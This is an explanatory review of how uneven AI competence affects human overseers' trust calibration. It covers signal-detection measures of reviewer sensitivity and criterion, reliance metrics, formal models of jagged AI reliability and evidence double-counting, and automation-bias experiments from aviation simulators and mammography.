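# Uneven AI competence and the calibration of human overseers' trust

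## What uneven competence, trust and calibration mean

Much work with artificial intelligence (AI) now consists of review. A system drafts a report, reads a scan, changes a program or proposes an action, and a person, called the overseer or reviewer, accepts, corrects or rejects the result. This job is hard because AI systems often fail where people don't expect them to. A system may do well on one task and badly on another that looks just as hard to a person, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to any single piece of work. The reviewer has to judge local reliability, the chance that the system is right on a particular task.

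### The jagged frontier

Researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the irregular boundary between what an AI system does well and what it does badly. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports an experiment in which 758 management consultants did realistic business tasks with or without the language model GPT-4. The study defined the frontier by how AI help affected the consultants' work, improving it on tasks inside the frontier and making it worse on tasks outside. Tasks on opposite sides could look equally difficult and belong to the same workflow. The term now also covers what a system can and cannot do on its own.

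The study also explains why workers find the boundary hard to see. Language models have abilities that nobody deliberately built into them, their wrong answers tend to be plausible, and developers gave users little guidance, so people learned by trial and error. The study contrasts idea generation, which was easy for the models of 2023, with basic mathematics, which was hard for some of them. That example is now dated, since OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

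AI systems have become much more capable, but their competence is still uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents (programs built on language models that carry out work in many steps) succeeded at research tasks without human intervention. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports both figures, and adds that the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. A single overall success rate would greatly understate how well the agents monitor training runs and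 overstate how well they write inference and serving code.

These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they cover only tasks that its researchers chose to delegate. As people learn what agents are good at, they will delegate more of those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. The figures also show that competence is uneven, but not that the differences are surprising. An engineer might well have guessed that writing serving code is harder than watching a training run, and uneven competence causes the most trouble when such guesses are wrong.

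### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how dependable a system is. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and argued for keeping the two apart, since they diverge in ordinary situations. An employee may have to use a system they distrust. Another may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them.

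*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = .425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what people did. Trust questionnaires are therefore weak evidence of how people behave, and even weaker evidence that their behaviour is sensible.

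Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself, is a well-known cause of overreliance.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability. If a system is right 84% of the time, a calibrated person expects it to be right 84% of the time. But trust can match reliability on average and still mismatch it on every single task, so an overseer also needs discrimination. This is the ability to trust right outputs more than wrong ones, whatever the overall level of trust.

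If a model gets one kind of output right 95% of the time and another kind right 40% of the time, 80 outputs of the first kind would include 76 right and 4 wrong, and 20 of the second would include 8 right and 12 wrong. Of the 100 outputs, 84 would be right and 16 wrong.

A reviewer who gives every output an 84% chance of being correct is calibrated on average, but is 11 points too pessimistic about each of the 80 strong outputs and 44 points too optimistic about each of the 20 weak ones. These misjudgements cancel exactly, since 80 × 11 equals 20 × 44. Suppose the reviewer has time to check 20 outputs, and a check always exposes an error. Unable to tell which outputs are weak, the reviewer picks at random and catches about 3 errors. A colleague who knows which kind is weak checks those 20 and catches 12. The first reviewer would need 75 random checks to catch that many on average.

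General caution does not close that gap. If a warning label led the first reviewer to believe that the model was right only 70% of the time, and the reviewer therefore checked 30 outputs at random, the reviewer would catch more errors, about 5, but would now be miscalibrated.

The colleague in the example has an easier task than real users do, because the two kinds of task are already labelled. Real users have to work out the error boundary, the line between cases where a system errs and cases where it does not, from whatever experience and information they have, and the line may not follow any category they can name. Working out this boundary is still the skill that matters. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) argue that safety in high-stakes uses of explainable AI depends on users recognising when reliability is high or low and adapting to it,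 which a change in their average trust does not achieve.

The arrangement also affects how finely a person must judge the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts decision support, where the user decides case by case how far to use the system, with delegation, as in a self-driving car, where the user decides whether to trust the system as a whole. Uneven competence makes that single decision difficult, because an agent that takes on both monitoring and serving code has no single level of reliability for the user's trust to match.

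### Suspicion and discernment

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, puts the distinction into numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to oversight by treating inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal that a human overseer has to detect. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. Let F, the false-alarm rate, be the share of right outputs that the reviewer also rejects. If z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

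d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), sensitivity (d′) measures how well the overseer can tell bad work from good, and the criterion (c) measures how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting work. An overseer with a lower c rejects work more readily.

Suppose three reviewers look at the same 100 outputs, 16 of them wrong, and accept or reject each one.

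| Reviewer | d′ | c | Wrong outputs rejected (of 16) | Right outputs rejected (of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 11 | 26 |
| More suspicious | 1 | −0.5 | 13 | 42 |
| More discerning | 2 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The suspicious reviewer and the discerning one catch the same 13 errors, but to do so the suspicious one rejects half the good work and the discerning one rejects less than a sixth. Anyone who counts only the caught errors will rate the two equally and reward reviewers for distrusting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of skill in using AI, therefore treats catching errors and leaving correct content alone as separate objectives, and requires a skilled candidate to do both.

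That work also describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how common errors are. If both kinds are equally harmful, a reviewer should reject an output once the evidence of an error outweighs the prior odds that the output is right. In the example, those odds are 19 to 1 for the strong kind of output and 2 to 3 for the weak kind. The reviewer should therefore require evidence more than 28 times as strong to reject an output of the strong kind as to reject one of the weak kind.

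The ordinary reviewer has a d′ of 1 on any single kind of task. If the reviewer knows which kind is weak and sets the best line for rejecting outputs of each kind, they catch about 10 of the 16 errors and reject only about 4 good outputs. This corresponds to a d′ of about 2 over the whole hundred. The whole gain comes from knowing where mistakes are likely, since the reviewer is no better than before at spotting mistakes within any one kind of task.

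A shift in criterion can easily be mistaken for an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised participants' overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the advice more often, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. If advice is right more often than wrong, the overall score can rise simply because people accept more of it.

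The criterion can also drift towards rejection. Chen and colleagues gave AI overseers, language models that audit another model's work, increasingly detailed accounts of the checks that the other model had supposedly made. The overseers still caught nearly every planted error, but one of them went from rejecting 58% of correct answers to rejecting 96%. People may well react differently, but the experiment shows that a criterion can move a long way while the hit rate barely changes.

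### Measuring appropriate reliance

Most experiments on AI advice ask a person for an answer, show the AI's answer, and let the person revise. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies. It supports two standard measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the advice.
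- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept the first answer.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out, agreement gives no clear sign of reliance. Neither measure is very informative alone, since a person who always switches to the system's answer scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and a person who never switches scores the reverse. In signal detection terms, a shift in criterion raises one measure and lowers the other, while a gain in sensitivity allows both to rise.

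*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of typical values. It pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They mostly stuck to their first answer in both cases, and the two rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, people lost accuracy by switching so rarely. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also took too little advice overall.

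Some of that stubbornness may come from the two-step method, which makes people commit to a judgment before they see AI advice. Ventura and colleagues note that this reduces overreliance. A more basic difficulty with applying RAIR and RSR to oversight is that a person who reviews a long report or a large change to a program usually has no initial answer to keep or change. Plain hit and false-alarm rates are a better measure for such work, provided somebody knows which outputs were wrong.

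### Why this matters for oversight

Langer and colleagues observe that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. In its guidance on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A reviewer with good average calibration but no ability to tell the AI's correct outputs from its errors can fall well short of that standard, as the 3 errors caught out of 16 suggest.

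The problem is pressing in two kinds of review. In the first, reviewers approve agents' actions, and a wrongly approved action takes effect. Their attention is also limited, so it matters a good deal which outputs they check closely. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. In the second, reviewers rate outputs that developers use to train models. A rater who cannot recognise errors on tasks the model does badly will score some faulty outputs highly, and training will push the model towards similar errors. A rater who scores everything low does little better, because this training depends on the difference between the scores of good and bad work.

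### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many errors a reviewer with a given belief would miss, but not whether people hold that belief. Laboratory experiments can test this. They can also establish causes, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong and assigns conditions at random. However, they are often unrealistic. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. Some experiments ask people only to predict where a model will succeed, which separates their beliefs about where the frontier lies from everything else that affects reliance.

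Field experiments with professionals add real expertise and realistic work, but usually cover only a few tasks. The researchers deliberately chose a task outside the frontier for the consultants, so the result shows what can happen there but not how often consultants face such tasks. Records of everyday review cover far more work under real deadlines, but they seldom show which of the accepted outputs were wrong, and the workers themselves chose what to delegate. Surveys measure attitudes, which are only loosely connected to behavior, as described above.

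Trials of new interfaces, training or disclosures can show whether a change helps only if they test people on both correct and incorrect outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that appropriate reliance requires people to both use good advice and resist bad advice. If a trial reports only a fall in overreliance, reviewers may have become better at judging outputs, or they may have stopped believing anything the system produces.

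## Formal models of reliance on an unevenly reliable system

Knowing which kind of output was weak made a large difference to the reviewers in the worked example above. Formal models can show how much such knowledge is worth in general and why it is hard to acquire. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a user who knows how reliable a system is on average but cannot tell how reliable it is on the task at hand. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker who learns how strong the AI's evidence is on each question but may combine it badly with their own evidence.

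### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the answers drift at random along the line. The difference between the answers to two tasks is normally distributed, with a variance equal to the distance between them. The system has the correct answers at randomly located points on the line, with an average density of λ points per unit of length, and has to interpolate everywhere else.

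If a task x lies between neighbouring known points a and b, the best estimate is on the straight line that joins the two known answers. The expected squared error of this estimate, its error variance, is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error variance is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. In a gap of length 8, for example, it is 0.875 at a distance of 1 from either end and 2 in the middle. Its average over the whole gap is a sixth of the gap's length.

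Long gaps therefore cause most of the error, and users meet them more often than their number suggests because long gaps cover more of the line and so contain more of the tasks. The average gap has length 1/λ, but the gap around a random task has average length 2/λ, since the nearest known point on each side is 1/λ away on average. Formally, gap lengths L have density λe^(−λL). The probability that a task falls into a gap is proportional to L, so the length of the gap containing a random task has density λ²Le^(−λL), with mean 2/λ. Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox.

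Gans gives the example of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A walker spends 20% of the crossing on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the bridge is suitable.

Doubling the density of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average halves to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, so the walker's is still 1.36 times the engineer's. Gans treats a larger AI system as a bridge with more pylons. The larger system makes smaller errors everywhere, but its unevenness relative to its own average stays the same, which may be why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

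That conclusion depends on where the new pylons go. One extra pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span would leave spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and lower the walker's average to 3.6 metres, nearly as good as doubling the density, with half as many new pylons. Gans shows that a developer who can add one more known point does best to put it in the middle of the longest gap. A benchmark that tests every gap once gives the developer no reason to do so, because a new point raises the score equally wherever it goes.

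### Relying on a system without seeing its weak spots

Gans models the decision to use the system on a task by setting the value of using it at 1 − (error variance / q) and the value of not using it at 0. The parameter q, which reflects the stakes, is the error variance at which an output stops being worth using. It is high where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and low where they do serious harm.

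Suppose a user cannot see local reliability and has to adopt the system for all tasks or none. The average gap around a task is 2/λ, and the average error variance in a gap is a sixth of its length, so the user should expect an error variance of 1/(3λ). The expected value of adopting is

1 − 1/(3λq)

and the user should adopt only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

Someone who reasoned from the average gap instead would expect half as much error and adopt the system once q reached 1/(6λ). An organisation that picks systems by a benchmark with one item per gap makes this mistake, so for stakes between the two thresholds it adopts a system that does its workers more harm than good if they rely on it blindly. Gans adds a second source of overreliance. Workers may delegate to save themselves effort even when the organisation loses by it.

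### What it is worth to see local reliability

The user in this calculation is calibrated on average but must either accept every bad output or give up every good one. A user who could see each task's error variance would use the system only where that variance was below q. Gans's formulas give the following values, on a scale where an error-free answer is worth 1.

| Density of known points | Value to a user who cannot see local reliability | Value to a user who can | Share of tasks the second user delegates |
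|---|---|---|---|
| Half the break-even level | 0 (does not adopt) | 0.18 | 35% |
| Break-even level | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| Twice the break-even level | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

Overseers who can see local reliability use the weakest system for about a third of tasks instead of none, and the strongest for 88% of tasks instead of all. General advice to trust AI more or less could not produce both changes.

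The table also gives the most that a user should spend, in time or money, on a check that reveals local reliability. This is 0.34 per task at the break-even level but only 0.05 at twice that density. Gans concludes that human review is worth most when a system is almost good enough to use without it. These figures assume a perfect signal. With a noisy one, the value lies between the two columns. Experiments are needed to show how people respond to real displays of reliability.

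### Learning the map by experience

Most users have to find out for themselves where a system works. Gans models this as a series of tests. Each test gives a noisy measurement of the system's error on one task, and the user assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. A good strategy is always to test the task one is least sure about. After t tests, the largest uncertainty left anywhere on the map (the variance of the user's estimate) is then at most about

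4σ²γ / t

where σ² is the noise in a single test and γ is the most that t tests could reveal about the map. Once early uncertainty has fallen to the level of the noise, this limit holds, and what matters is how fast γ grows.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on how many ways tasks differ. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability varies (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2), cutting the limit to a tenth takes about 16 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect and about 1,000 times as many if they differ in ten. This fits the common experience that people quickly learn what a system can do within a fixed routine but struggle to learn what it can do in open-ended work.

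Gans calls the result a speed limit on mastery, which is a little too strong. The formula gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees that a systematic tester learns at least this fast, but it doesn't rule out faster learning.

Ordinary users have a more serious problem, because testing the least certain tasks means giving the system work it may well get wrong. A cautious user delegates a task only if the estimated error, plus a margin for uncertainty, is below q. Gans proves that if this user gets feedback only on the tasks they delegate, an improvement too far from the tasks they have tried has no effect on them until they happen to try something near it. An engineer who stopped asking an agent for serving code after early failures would not find out that a later version writes it well. Improvements near the edge of what the user already delegates do spread, because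 success there makes neighbouring tasks look safer.

The trap Gans describes produces only underreliance because of two favourable assumptions, that updates never make the system worse at anything and that the user receives feedback on every delegated task. But a reviewer who accepts a plausible wrong answer often gets no feedback, and can go on believing that a weak region is safe. Reviewers would need to make occasional thorough checks on both sides of the boundary, to discover new strengths outside it and unnoticed failures within it.

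### How far the assumptions hold

Real tasks differ in many ways at once, so representing them as points on a line is a drastic simplification. In more dimensions, each known point has a region of tasks that are closer to it than to any other known point. A random task still tends to fall in a large region, so the inspection paradox still applies. Gans acknowledges that the particular numbers, including the factor of 2 and the threshold of 1/(3λ), may not hold.

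The assumption of optimal interpolation is more doubtful. The system in the model always gives the best estimate its knowledge allows, but a language model may well do worse, which would raise the threshold for adoption. The formula also makes reliability change gradually, since the error variances of two tasks a distance d apart can never differ by more than d. Yet Gans introduces the problem with systems that answer one prompt correctly and fail when the wording changes slightly. The model can produce such a jump only if two prompts that look alike to a person are far apart on the line. That is quite possible and fits the idea of a jagged frontier, but it weakens the results about learning, which rely on the user having a good sense of which tasks are similar.

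The claim that benchmarks are twice as optimistic as experience depends mostly on the assumption that tasks fall evenly along the line. If a walker spent 80% of the time on the 2-metre spans, the average span underfoot would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's figure of 5 metres would be too pessimistic. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) allows each organisation its own mix of tasks and finds that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the organisation uses the system most for what it does worst. There is good reason to expect the opposite in many workplaces, because developers collect data where demand is high, and users such as OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Benchmarks also differ in their mix of tasks. BIG-bench, a suite of 204 tasks, deliberately includes many rare ones, so a poor average on it may understate how well a system does everyday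 work. The claim therefore applies to one kind of benchmark and one pattern of use. Gans's second paper advises developers to report performance by type of task so that organisations can reweight the figures for their own work, and this advice holds more widely.

The threshold for adoption is also based on the assumption that harm is proportional to error variance, so only the average matters. Gans relaxes this assumption and lets large errors do disproportionate harm. Users with low stakes then do better with a system that has a better average but worse extremes, while users with high stakes do better with a more even one. For example, a reviewer of medical or legal work might reasonably prefer the more even system despite its lower overall score.

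Gans tests none of these predictions on people. The paper cites the experiment with management consultants as motivation, but that experiment did not measure how densely GPT-4's knowledge covered the consultants' tasks or how much error they could tolerate. Both are needed to calculate the threshold against which to compare their behaviour. Separate experiments have measured people's beliefs about where language models succeed, but these do not show whether people adopt the models at the right threshold.

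### Counting the same evidence twice

Kong and colleagues study a problem that would remain even if every output came with an honest statement of its reliability. A person with some evidence of their own has to choose between two answers, and an AI system then reports the strength of its evidence, perhaps as a probability. If the person and the AI both rely on the same textbook derivation, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. Treating it as two independent opinions is called correlation neglect, and it makes the person too confident.

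The model breaks evidence down into cues, such as the physical principles that bear on a mechanics question. Let s be the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Let h be the total strength of the person's evidence and m that of the AI's, both as log-odds, which are positive if the evidence favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. A person who ignores the overlap chooses according to the sign of

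h + βm

where β is the weight they put on the AI's evidence. Kong and colleagues call β trust, though it is closer to reliance. A fully rational person would set the weights according to s. At worst, the AI would then do them no good, and it could never make them less accurate on average.

Without that correction, using an AI can make a person less accurate, and up to a point a more accurate AI lowers their accuracy further. Consider a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone, gives the AI's evidence full weight (β = 1), and already has 90% of its cues. According to the model's formulas, as the AI's own accuracy rises from 50% (chance) to 65%, the person's accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1%. This happens because the AI adds almost no new information at this stage but makes the person count some of their cues twice at the expense of the others. A rational person would give the AI's evidence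 only about 13% as much weight as their own. Once the AI's accuracy passes 65%, its new information starts to raise the person's accuracy, which returns to 76.0% when the AI reaches about 74%. Above 77%, the AI is more accurate alone than the two are together.

A more capable assistant therefore lowers accuracy only if it is still fairly weak and most of its evidence is redundant. For the AI to do any harm compared with working alone, s must exceed 1 − β/2, which means an overlap of more than half for someone who gives the AI full weight. Under the formulas, the loss at full weight is at most about 1.4 percentage points, whatever the overlap and the abilities of the two sides, though people who give the AI's evidence more than full weight can lose more. A lower β protects people who double-count, so Kong and colleagues argue that full trust is not always the right target. However, a lower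 β also reduces how much these people gain from an AI that has evidence they lack.

### How the model fits ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of crowd workers' answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered a question, stated their confidence, consulted either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers and includes only conversations in which the AI recommended a definite option.

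Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Those who used GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o's recommendations were right 88.4% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. Those who used Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's 78.7%. Newer models have since overtaken both systems, so today workers would more typically do better to copy the AI on questions of this kind.

The estimate of β was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's information little more than a quarter of its rational weight. Kong and colleagues read this as substantial undertrust, but the number is hard to interpret because they measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in about 50 separate attempts. Workers never saw this record, only a single conversation. Like Gans's user, they could not see local reliability, but Kong and colleagues compared them with someone who could.

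The estimate of β is also ambiguous, because it reflects how closely workers' success followed the AI's from question to question. A worker who copied every recommendation, including the wrong ones, would score close to 1. A worker who accepted all the right recommendations and rejected all the wrong ones would score 0, because their answers would be correct whether or not the AI's were. A low β can therefore be a sign of good discrimination as well as of underreliance.

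Kong and colleagues found that ChatBench workers gave the right final answer in about 38% of cases where GPT-4o recommended a wrong one, and a wrong final answer in about 9% of cases where it recommended the right one. For Llama the figures were 33% and 8%. They detected no difference between the two systems in how workers responded to right and wrong recommendations. Workers seem not to have relied more on the better assistant, although each used only one and could not compare the two.

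Cases of disagreement give clearer evidence of underreliance. When GPT-4o contradicted a worker's first answer, workers followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. The same kind of rule would have made Llama's users 1.4 percentage points less accurate, probably because workers could read and judge the AI's reasoning, while the rule used only two rough numbers. Encouraging people to rely more on AI would thus have helped those using GPT-4o, the stronger system, but might have hurt those using Llama.

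ChatBench provides little evidence about double-counting. Kong and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely, but their two methods gave estimates of 0.315 and 1 on a scale from 0 (complete neglect) to 1 (full awareness). Their direct estimate of the overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, though it reached about 20% in mathematics. At the estimated β, an AI could make people less accurate than they were alone only if the overlap exceeded 86%. The study therefore could not have observed a better assistant making people less accurate, and this prediction remains untested on people. Overlap may be much higher in review than in a quiz, since a reviewer often reads the same files as the AI or learns about the AI's work mainly from the AI's own summary.

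## Laboratory experiments with earlier automation

The models above assume that people act on what they know about a system's reliability. Long before language models existed, human factors psychologists, who study how people work with machines, tested whether people do this, often in simulated cockpits. Each automated aid did one narrow job, and the experimenters planted the faults, so they could tell exactly which ones people missed.

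### Errors of omission and commission

A person who misses a problem because an automated aid failed to report it makes an error of omission. Following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is an error of commission.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied these errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges for events that required a button press, 100 of them over eight trials. The aid was meant to announce each event and recommend a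 response, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or gauges contradicted each one.

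The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events and students without it to 83.7. Skitka's averages imply that the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an aid that was wrong on more than about a fifth of events would do more harm than good. The aid alone would have scored 88, so the students' supervision added almost nothing, even though they had perfect instruments in front of them.

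The aid's announcements and instructions were each 94% reliable, but the students estimated about 81% and 82% on average. They trusted the aid too little and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so overestimating the aid does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of .44 for omissions and .66 for commissions. Students who thought that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, so lower trust may have offered some protection. But these are correlations among 39 people who were questioned after the task, and their experience of it may have shaped their answers.

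In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. Pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commissions from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. A likely reason is that students could check a wrong instruction, but had no cue to check anything when the automation gave no instruction.

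### Constant and variable reliability

Skitka's aid was about equally reliable throughout. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people in total, on what happens when reliability changes over time. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described an experiment of this design with 24 people, probably the first of the two.

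Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The routine corrected the ones it detected, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others. The routine detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block for half of the constant-reliability group, and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, so reliability averaged about 72% in both groups.

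The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the routine's failures they caught in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. The variable group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. The constant group then improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

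The variable group's vigilance did not come with slower responses or worse steering and fuel management. Both groups had also done the monitoring task about equally well by hand, so the difference came from how they supervised the automated routine. In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People evidently could detect the failures, but did not look often enough when they had other tasks to do.

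These results suggest that visible variation keeps people alert, but they don't quite show that long runs of success make people careless. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose routine always worked at 87.5% and those whose routine always worked at 56.25%, who had seven failures to catch in every ten minutes. The unchanging reliability seems to have been what mattered. The researchers proposed that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first meet it, and that unchanging experience reinforces that attitude. However, the comparison between the two constant levels is weak evidence, because if the groups were of equal size, it involved only six people at each level.

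An AI system with uneven competence could keep reviewers alert in the same way, but only if they encounter both its strengths and its weaknesses. The variable group encountered both within 20 minutes. A reviewer who gives an agent the same kind of work for weeks is more like the constant group, even if the agent's competence is uneven across other kinds of work. Detection rates alone also can't show whether the variable group got better at telling a malfunction from a normal fluctuation or only became more ready to respond.

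### One level of trust for several aids

A supervisor who knows that one part of a system is weaker than another should watch the weaker part more closely. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people make this distinction. In a simulated drone flight, 36 participants monitored two gauges, each with its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. The participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judging each aid separately. Researchers call this pattern system-wide trust.

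In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in people's eye movements. Their 96 participants monitored three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. If events were equally common on all three, 60% of the failures would have occurred on the least reliable display and only 10% on the most reliable. But participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment, and they detected failures about as well on one as on another. They also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which fits Skitka's finding that silent failures are hard to correct.

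Of the experiments in this section, these most closely resemble the problem of the jagged frontier. Participants had separate displays with stable differences in reliability, which should have made the differences easy to learn, but they still treated the system as a single unit. Foroughi and colleagues call system-wide trust a default, which leaves open whether more experience or explicit information could help people distinguish between the displays.

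### Seeing errors and learning their cause

People can also overreact to errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which university students used an automated aid to help decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first trusted the aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

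The explanation thus made the students more willing to accept the aid's answers, whether right or wrong. Knowing in general why a system makes mistakes can make them seem excusable without making them easier to find. To help people tell right answers from wrong ones, an explanation would have to tell them which visible features of a slide made the aid likely to err.

The students in this study relied too little on an aid whose errors they had seen, while Skitka's students relied too much on one they knew to be fallible. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The first group's main job was to look for a soldier in each slide, so they formed their own opinion of every case. Skitka's students were busy steering and had to look away from the target to check a gauge.

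### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Unlike students in a simulator, radiologists can rely on professional skill. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

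The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last two columns are calculated from those results. Overall accuracy assumes 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, as in the last 40 cases.

| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Overall accuracy | d′ (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 0.2 |
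| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 0.8 |

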